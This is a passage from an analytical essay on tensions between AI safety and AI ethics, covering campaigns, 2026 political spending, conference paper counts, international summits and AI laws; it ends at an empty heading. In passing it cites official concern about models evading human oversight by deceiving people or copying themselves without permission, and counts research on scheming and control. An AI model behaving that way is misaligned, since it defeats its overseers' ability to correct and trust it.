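Later that October, shortly before the British government held the first global summit on AI safety, a different set of campaigners complained that they had too little access. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), published by the organisers, lists the signatories, who included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States, which together represented tens of millions of workers.

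The signatories complained that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks from the most advanced systems and neglected people who had been fired by an algorithm or wrongly profiled when applying for a loan. They also objected to who could attend, saying that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited" while the companies that built the systems helped to shape the rules. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, one of the letter's three organisers, said that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table".

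These are good grounds for saying that the summit's organisers sidelined unions and rights groups, since the people left out are well placed to report it. They show less clearly that the focus on extinction was to blame, because a government could also hold a closed meeting with technology companies about hiring software. The signatories also argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations" for managing future risks.

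AI Now and AlgorithmWatch, the European group for which Loi and colleagues wrote their position paper, both focus mainly on holding companies to account. Both want more regulation of systems already in use, and they disagree with the extinction campaigners partly about which law should come first.

### Whether the movement needs ordinary people

For years, many people in AI safety preferred to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private. Groups such as ControlAI, which lobbies legislators for binding limits on superintelligence, and PauseAI, which organises protests, made the argument to people outside that circle. Protests have so far been small. In March 2026 a rally called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most of the protesters were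 men, and nearly all were white.

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing outreach for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the movement needs allies who are angry about lost jobs, surveillance or data centres. He argues that AI safety campaigners will never have as much money as the industry, so they need voters, and that Congress will write its laws around whichever groups turn up. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, says that no solution will benefit him if "brown people don't have a voice". Transformer notes that the people AI already affects most directly, such as women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi, are also the least represented in the field. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit about extinction risk, calls such concerns "side roads" to the same destination.

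The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also expects that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction, the one concern it exists to address.

Leicht fears that jobs and child safety will push extinction risk out of legislation, which is the distraction hypothesis in reverse. Like the critics of the extinction campaigns, he assumes that legislators can attend to only one set of concerns. McCoy and Sherman assume the opposite, that someone who comes to a meeting about a data centre may stay to hear the argument about superintelligence. In a poll cited in the article, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. This result gives some support to both sides, because campaigners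 may need allies to get existential risk onto the agenda at all, but those allies would probably have other priorities.

Trying to enlist anger also carries a risk of violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Transformer argues that organised politics would give angry people a better outlet, as it has in the climate movement. That is plausible, but one attack is not enough evidence to test it.

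Some people who long took the quiet approach have already changed strategy. In February 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI met Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known critics of billionaires in American politics.

### Political money in 2026

The industry's own campaigners instead used super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. Public First started a few months later to counter it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with it, on condition that none of Anthropic's money went to elections.

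The networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who sought the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in New York. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state bill aimed at severe harm from the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that he lost in June but thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

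After that the committees became more cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Bot Mutiny also reports that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

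Cryptocurrency and AI committees did poorly in the November midterms. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they spent $250 million together, about $170 million of it from the cryptocurrency side. In races where the money could have changed the result, most of it went to candidates who lost. Committees can still advertise a high success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, as White shows for the cryptocurrency group Fairshake. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI committees also lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it is a rival group and has an interest in saying so.

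The money may have had influence even in elections where the side it backed lost. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write a bill, and spending records wouldn't show it. Bores's defeat also doesn't prove that the money was effective, since his opponent might have won without it.

### Testing the industry-interest theory

According to the industry-interest theory, companies talk about extinction because it makes their products seem powerful and helps them avoid rules on present harm. The one-sentence statement fits this theory well, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it without committing to anything. None of the three was among the prominent signatories of the pause letter or the call for a ban, either of which would have restricted their companies. OpenAI's president later helped fund a campaign against binding rules.

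The choice of Bores as a target fits less well with the idea that companies want talk of catastrophe to divert legislators from surveillance or hiring software. Bores wrote a bill about catastrophe, which should have suited such companies, but Leading the Future's donors spent millions to defeat him. The simplest explanation is that the donors dislike most regulation. The marketing part of the theory could still be true, because a company can hint that its product is dangerously powerful while opposing every rule that such a danger would justify.

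Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by commercial interest. Its chief executive signed the statement, and the company has since paid for advocacy of tighter regulation. This could still be self-interested, since strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. But if supporting and opposing regulation both count as evidence of commercial interest, the theory predicts nothing. To test it, critics would have to say in advance which rules Anthropic would oppose, such as a ban on releasing its own best model.

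"Industry" is also too broad a word for the people involved. Meta's leaders would have had as much reason as anyone to advertise a powerful product, yet they stayed off the list in 2023. Many of the investors who fight regulation have never claimed that AI might kill everyone. Even so, some people in AI safety are uncomfortable that people who warn about AI are also building it. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted by Transformer, said that people would suspect something had gone wrong if worried climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies.

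Campaigns against the companies are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the theory. They became sharper in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and important staff who remained there publicly endorsed his warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Two weeks earlier, Joe Benton had left the company's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because none can risk falling behind.

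Bengio made a similar complaint to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, saying that the companies admitted to catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Days later he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026).

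A call for skilled staff to quit is hard to explain as an attempt to advertise their company. It also contradicts years of advice within the movement, whose careers service, 80,000 Hours, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics like Gebru could reply that even a hostile warning adds to the hype, because it rests on the assumption that the machines are extraordinarily powerful. That may be true, but it concerns the warning's effects rather than anyone's motives, and testing it would require evidence of how investors and customers responded.

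Bengio also partly fits the proponents' account, which predicts that people change their minds when the technology improves. He writes that "motivated reasoning" led him to play down colleagues' warnings for a long time, until ChatGPT made this impossible. However, he is not an independent witness, because he had heard the arguments for years and his nonprofit, LawZero, received its first $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). The same donors therefore help fund some of the companies' most prominent opponents.

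His speech to the Security Council is evidence of remarkable access, but not of his open letter's influence. Coxon and Benton can't be counted as examples of that influence, because both had left before he published the letter.

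## Counts of research papers

Research papers usually take months to produce, so counting them gives a steadier picture of what a field works on than headlines, which a campaign can change within a week. Two studies are based on counts of AI safety and AI ethics papers at major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro asked whether research on harm to Black communities had grown along with safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller asked how often people in the two fields write papers together.

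### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of papers from ten conferences. Four cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. The first seven, which Silva and Oduro call "mainstream" venues, published 97.5 percent of the papers.

Nobody could read that many abstracts closely, so they used language models to sort them in two stages:

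1. A cheap model put every paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. When unsure, it had to choose ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover a lost one. It kept 8,374 papers.
2. A newer version of the model went through those abstracts again with much longer instructions and scored how central the ethics or safety concern was. Papers that raised it only as a side note dropped out, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each of these, the model also recorded the main topic, the kind of evidence, any mention of harm to people and how the paper treated race.

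The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with building weapons. The reliability class covered work on making narrower systems robust or explaining their decisions.

A model can make the same mistake thousands of times, so Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of the papers with a model from a different family. Two models can also agree by luck, and the usual correction for this is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

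kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the models agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. Kappa was 0.89 for whether to keep a paper at the first stage and 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities. It was lowest for the score of how central the concern was. The models agreed on 85 percent of papers, but they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance because most papers pass this test. Kappa was therefore (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46. This makes the totals of 4,226 and 2,182 less certain than the findings about race.

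One of the two authors then settled 131 disagreements between the models by hand and sided with the study's original label in 96 of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check relied on one person with an interest in the result, and it could not catch papers that both models had misread in the same way.

### Safety overtakes ethics

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
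| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Most of the growth in safety papers came after 2023, from 160 that year to 580 in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. This timing fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, since researchers need time to change subject and get a paper accepted, but it fits the campaigns and grants of 2023 equally well.

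In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by only 69 overall, a small margin given that the totals depend on the study's weakest label. The lead was much clearer at the mainstream venues, with 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

Safety papers overtook ethics papers even though the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share of all papers rose. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so safety papers did not have to displace ethics papers.

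The record at mainstream venues is more mixed. Ethics made up roughly 3 percent of their papers in 2020–2022, roughly 5 percent in 2023–2024, and 4.2 percent in 2025. Silva and Oduro report the 2025 figure and describe it as a fall. The two earlier figures are estimates, calculated from the 2025 figure, the totals, and Silva and Oduro's report that the three ethics conferences published 40 percent of all ethics papers in 2020–2022 and 32 percent in 2023–2025. If these counts show displacement, it is probably in 2025, though one year is too little to establish a trend.

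Following individual researchers' careers would give better evidence of displacement. Someone who published on biased hiring software in 2021 and on attacks against chatbots in 2025 may have switched because jobs and grants had moved to the second topic. Neither pair of researchers tracked careers.

The number of papers on a topic can also rise while its share of all papers falls. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field, counts 992 papers in the broader category of "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 28.8 percent. Over the same year, the number of papers accepted at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences grew by 35 percent. If the two sets of conferences are similar, responsible AI's share of papers fell.

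### Few of the safety papers are about catastrophe

The growth of safety research is weak evidence that extinction risk has taken over the conferences. Three topics account for 72 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers: interpretability, red-teaming, and training models to behave as intended. The topics closest to the public warnings are rare:

| Main topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
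| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control (containing a model that may be working against its developers) | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| Total | 28 of 2,182 (1.3%) |

Silva and Oduro treat these 28 papers as the field's whole output on catastrophic risk, which is too strict. Each paper has only one main topic, and someone may study interpretability because they fear a deceptive superintelligence. Another 113 papers cover scalable oversight, which deals with supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Adding those, 37 papers on the theory of agents and alignment, and three on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave brings the total to 181, which is still a small minority at about 8 percent.

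Theoretical work of the kind that MIRI's researchers pursued hardly grew, from six safety papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, and its share of all safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Over the same period, research on attacking and constraining language models went from a minor topic to more than half of the field. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to want such research, whatever its managers think about extinction.

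Silva and Oduro left out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, so they missed much of the newest safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh addressed this by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to the peer-reviewed papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). Even in that collection, the most common methods were for making systems robust to unusual inputs and attacks. Counting only conference papers also leaves out some ethics research, such as articles in law and sociology journals, and nobody has measured which field is undercounted more.

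Silva and Oduro also found that only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. They didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk on its own, or a general reference to "harmful content", as harm to people, so an abstract warning that a model could help someone start a pandemic might be excluded. The figure does show that safety researchers seldom say which people an ordinary failure would hurt, and this hardly changed as the field grew.

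Safety and ethics papers also differ in the evidence they use. About 94 percent of safety papers use automated measurements, such as a model's score on a fixed set of questions, while about 1 percent include studies of people and 0.8 percent examine systems in actual use. Among ethics papers, 69 percent use automated measurements and about a tenth include studies of people. A benchmark can show that a filter blocks 90 percent of abusive messages, but finding out whose harmless messages it also blocks takes a different kind of study.

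### Race and the Global South

None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its title or abstract. Eight mention race, six of them only as a label in a dataset. Across both fields, Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that treat race as a substantial or central topic. The three ethics conferences published 139 of these, although they published only 2.5 percent of all papers. The four machine learning conferences published 30.

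Silva and Oduro warn that their definitions contribute to some of these results. They class most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so their count of safety papers that mention race will usually exclude a paper on a chatbot's racist answers.

To avoid this problem, they use three measures that they consider independent of the classes. The first, how often safety papers mention race, isn't really independent, because it covers only the papers that the definition left in the safety class. The two better measures are where papers on race appeared and the vocabulary their abstracts use. Only 3 of the 254 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

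Papers about the side effects of safety measures are the most telling cases. Several researchers found that toxicity filters, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The filters are meant to protect people, so their failures could easily count as safety failures, but the researchers described them as fairness problems.

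Silva and Oduro start from Sylvia Wynter's argument about who counts as fully human, and conclude that whether people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who is harmed. The counts are consistent with that, but also with the more ordinary explanation that people who study dialect and discrimination write for conferences where reviewers know the subject. Either way, someone who reads only safety papers will rarely come across this research.

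Ethics researchers have not paid much attention to these communities either. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, at least 77, or 1.8 percent, name Black or African-diaspora communities; the model missed a few others. More than half of the papers that focus on race refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities". Global South or decolonial perspectives are the main topic of 42 ethics papers, and labour, including the work of preparing training data, is the main topic of 58, compared with 949 for privacy. Some research on poorer countries will be counted under other topics, since a paper on biased lending software in Kenya could count as fairness, but this is unlikely to fully explain why the Global South share is as low as 1 percent.

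This supports the prediction from theories of coloniality that groups missing from AI safety would also be missing from AI ethics, so moving researchers from safety to ethics might do little for those groups. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy. A paper can also name a community in its abstract without any of its members having a say in the research, and these counts do not include who wrote the papers.

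### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author by adding up the scores of that author's papers.

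They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together. In a hypothetical example, Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and each has written a paper with the other two. Dev, Ema and Finn work on ethics and have done the same. Chloe has also written a paper with Dev.

Homophily is the share of ties that join two people from the same field. In the example, six of the seven ties stay within a field, so homophily is 6/7, or 86 percent. To judge whether that is high, a researcher can randomly shuffle the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the six people while keeping the ties fixed. On average, 40 percent of the ties would then join people with the same label, so 86 percent indicates real separation.

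Bridge concentration measures how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. It uses the shortest path between two people, which is the chain of co-authors with the fewest steps. The example has nine pairs, each with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. The shortest path from Ana to Ema goes through Chloe and then Dev. Chloe is a go-between for six of the nine pairs, or 67 percent. If she left the network, no path would connect the two fields.

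Roytburg and Miller limited the real network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Homophily was 83.1 percent, and the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields.

The homophily figure is well above chance, since about half of the ties would stay within a field if people chose co-authors without regard to field. But two features of the method exaggerate the divide. First, people who write a safety paper together all get a safety score from it, so every shared paper makes its authors look more alike. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. Second, 51 percent of the authors have a mixed record, and Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out of the calculation or assigned each to one side, because the reported percentages for safety, for ethics and overall fit a network with only two categories.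 However, a mixed record can be a weak sign of collaboration, because one term from the other field's list is enough to produce it.

Most of the bridge concentration would exist even if safety and ethics were arbitrary labels, because prolific authors with many collaborators connect all sorts of people. With shuffled labels, the same small group was on 52.9 percent of the paths. Roytburg and Miller also call the links fragile because paths through the top 1 percent largely disappear when they remove the 50 best-connected authors, but the shuffled network breaks down almost as fast.

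Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher can reach each other within five steps, fewer than the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But in an appendix to the preprint, they report that only 15 percent of pairs within ethics can do so, compared with 23.6 percent within safety. At that distance, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent gap between the fields may come from ethics researchers being spread across groups that seldom work together.

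### Why the totals differ

The two studies cover the same years and most of the same conferences, but they disagree about the size of each field.

| | *Whose Safety?* | *Mind the Gap!* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers searched | 69,290 | 102,329 |
| Safety papers | 2,182 | 2,874 |
| Ethics papers | 4,226 | 2,959 |
| Mixed papers | no such class | 609 |
| Robustness and explainability | mostly in a separate class | part of safety |
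| NeurIPS and ICML in 2025 | included | not included |

Ethics papers outnumber safety papers almost two to one in one count, but the numbers are nearly equal in the other. To investigate the difference, Silva and Oduro compared how the two studies classified the 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. They agreed with Roytburg and Miller on 81 percent of the ethics papers, but on only 27 percent of the safety papers. They had put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. A paper on helping an image classifier cope with blurred photographs could be safety research in one study and reliability research in the other.

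The omission of NeurIPS and ICML also matters, because they published more than 8,600 papers in 2025, the year safety research grew most. Silva and Oduro's ethics total is probably larger partly because they counted privacy-preserving machine learning as ethics.

The claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025 therefore holds under Silva and Oduro's definitions. Counting their reliability class as safety could move the crossover to an earlier year. Under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour, most research on discrimination is safety research, so one field could not be said to overtake the other. The rapid growth of work on attacking and constraining language models is a more robust finding, because it depends less on how the fields are defined.

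### Joining the fields through shared problems

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, and had a language model score how far each paper dealt with the other field's arguments and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. The fights reported in newspapers are rare in the research. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field's perspective, 26 of them from ethics.

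Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission is deliberate. Someone who writes about speech recognition for regional accents may have no reason to bring up superintelligence. The scores are also rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations.

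They propose connecting the fields through problems that both already study, without trying to merge the communities or reconcile their philosophies. They think separate lines of inquiry have value, and that a forced synthesis could weaken both. One shared problem is explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Ethics researchers want explanations that a rejected loan applicant can use, while safety researchers want to predict and control what the model will do next. Both fields also study unreliable benchmarks.

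Existing work that connects the fields is most often about human values. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider real attempts to bridge the fields, 31 percent deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged papers. Typically, the bridging papers take a safety technique for training a model on people's preferences and examine whose preferences the model should learn. None of the 59 deals with robustness to attacks, one of the largest topics in safety.

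Roytburg and Miller make three more specific suggestions:

- **Shared benchmarks.** A model would have to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its restrictions, and also treat different groups fairly.
- **Shared venues.** Conferences would run joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Roytburg and Miller presented their own paper at a conference founded to unite safety and ethics, and they note that even its call for papers tends to put the two in separate tracks.
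- **Shared methods.** Interpretability tools could help auditors find where a model's bias comes from. Methods for involving the public in design could help safety researchers to decide which "human values" a system should follow.

A shared benchmark would expose conflicts but not settle them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that gains in privacy can reduce fairness, that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for choosing between them. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions handle differences over priorities by making separate departments responsible for separate concerns. They also want people to say publicly when they agree with the other side, for instance when someone in ethics accepts that recent progress in AI is not all hype.

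Some people reject bridging altogether, though Bristow and colleagues think they are a minority. Others would accept it on conditions. For example, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

Silva and Oduro worry instead that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". For example, a joint benchmark for toxicity filters could record how often a filter blocks harmless posts in African American English as well as how much abuse it catches. But if engineers alone decided which posts were harmless, speakers of the dialect would have no more say than before.

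## Summits, laws and company safety rules

Governments began talking about extinction within months of the one-sentence statement. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who examined 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite her speech as a sign that stories of catastrophe were already shaping policy.

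But her proposals hardly depended on the warning. Later in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, she said the Commission's "number one priority" was AI that develops in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". She pointed to the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted in 2021, two years before the warning. Her newer proposals were a scientific panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one for climate change, and time on European supercomputers for start-ups. Politicians can quote a warning without changing their plans, so the commitments that governments and companies later made are a better test of whether extinction risk dominated.

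### Bletchley Park and the first safety institutes

Seven weeks later the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Their strongest warning was that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control of a system, and they did not use the word "extinction".

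Unions and rights groups had complained that the summit neglected people AI was already hurting. The signatories of the declaration partly addressed this complaint by calling fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important". But they welcomed other people's work on these issues "in existing fora", and their own agenda covered only the most advanced models. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of those models' risks and to develop national policies for managing them, including safety tests. The organisers could fairly defend this choice because the OECD and UNESCO already had principles on AI ethics, whereas hardly any government could test a frontier model.

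The signatories offered developing countries help building their own AI capacity. They did not mention Indigenous peoples or the workers who label training data.

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. These government bodies test advanced models, often before release. The British institute's original plans covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also AI's effects on society. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

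### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in May 2024, governments described catastrophic risks more specifically. The Australian government published *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) with a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. The ministers described two kinds of "severe risks". A model might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe. At the same summit, 16 companies promised to publish their own safety rules.

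In the Seoul documents, innovation, inclusivity and safety are equal goals. The words "fairness" and "bias", both used at Bletchley, do not appear. The ministers referred instead to privacy, human rights, "vulnerable groups" and linguistic diversity, and again left out Indigenous peoples. Ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and India signed the longer statement, but only ten rich countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and its annex on cooperation between safety institutes.

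France shifted the focus of the summits away from safety in February 2025. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the five themes of the Paris statement as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety but added little to it. Fifty-eight countries signed, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, while the British government complained that the statement did not address national security enough.

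A year later, the summit was held in the Global South for the first time (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 endorsements of the declaration, including from the United States, Britain and China. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) later put the total at 89 countries and the EU.

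| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier models; most of the work plan | Bias, privacy and fairness, mainly for other bodies | Help for developing countries to build capacity |
| Seoul, 2024 | Weapons and models that evade oversight; thresholds to follow | Privacy and human rights; no mention of bias | Joint research and training |
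| Paris, 2025 | Mostly a reference to earlier summits | Work, the environment and false information | Wider access to AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "Secure and trusted" AI as one of seven pillars | Social empowerment and energy use | The main theme, with economic growth |

The later summits offer a rough test of whether concern about catastrophic risk kept present harms off the agenda. If it did, present harms should have received more attention once that concern receded. Some did, since the Paris signatories paid more attention to jobs and the environment, but much of the attention shifted to business. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that international meetings turned from safety and governance towards "sovereignty, investment, and adoption". The signatories in New Delhi wrote that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, according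 to the text in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). India's technology minister cited more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment when announcing the summit's success.

### What the institutes stopped doing

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The institute kept its work on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

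The American change was more openly political. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In March *Wired* reported that new instructions to scientists working with the US institute had dropped mention of "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and called for reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks now included testing for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems.

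This is the clearest case of institutions dropping work on a present harm while keeping work on catastrophic ones. Critics of the extinction campaigns could take it as confirmation, but the officials who made the cuts were hardly followers of those campaigns, and Washington dropped "safety" along with "fairness". Work on weapons and hacking survived because security officials care about those dangers whether or not they think AI could end humanity. The campaigners may have contributed indirectly to this outcome by building institutes around a list of dangers that a government could later keep while discarding everything else.

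### The EU AI Act

Oldenburg and Papyshev offer the European Union's AI Act as an example of law informed by critical scholars, who study AI's present harms. Most of the Act fits that description. The Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much they threaten health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons, reading employees' emotions. Hiring, credit, education, policing and border control are among the "high-risk" uses. A company that sells software to rank job applicants would have to check its training data for bias, keep records, and make sure a person can oversee and overrule the results.

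One chapter, containing six of the law's 113 articles, sets the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The law classes some of these models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

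The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, describe systemic risk broadly, including discrimination as well as weapons and self-copying models. The voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply, published in July 2025, is narrower. Developers must consider a range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but there are only four they must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Bareis and colleagues note that Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and they treat this as a sign of the existential-risk movement's influence. Bengio's role is better evidence than von der Leyen's speech, because the drafters were deciding what companies had to do.

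The systemic-risk rules also began to apply earlier, in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for those covering uses such as hiring. This would postpone some of the protections for rights that make up much of the Act. The Commission wanted to ease the burden on business, and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Concern about extinction had little to do with the proposal.

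### State laws in America

American states have regulated catastrophic AI risk more directly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois, all built around transparency, published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. California's 2025 law followed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The new law dropped much of the earlier bill's liability provisions and relies mainly on disclosure.

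California's definition of catastrophe sets a threshold far below extinction. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as the model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A large industrial accident could do as much damage. Discrimination against a million job applicants would not qualify, because it is neither a single incident nor on the list.

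Bareis and colleagues report the criticism that bills like SB 1047 steer American debate towards speculative threats and away from immediate ones. Illinois does not fit this criticism well because it has legislated on both, though one state cannot settle the matter. Its legislators amended the state's human rights law in 2024 to stop employers using AI that discriminates, with effect from January 2026, and later passed their frontier law on catastrophic risks.

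The same paper is much less convincing about Washington. Bareis and colleagues write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. But Andreessen has campaigned against AI regulation, Vance played down safety in Paris, and the administration opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Officials' actions in 2025 show little sign that existential risk was at the centre of US policy.

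### Washington changes course

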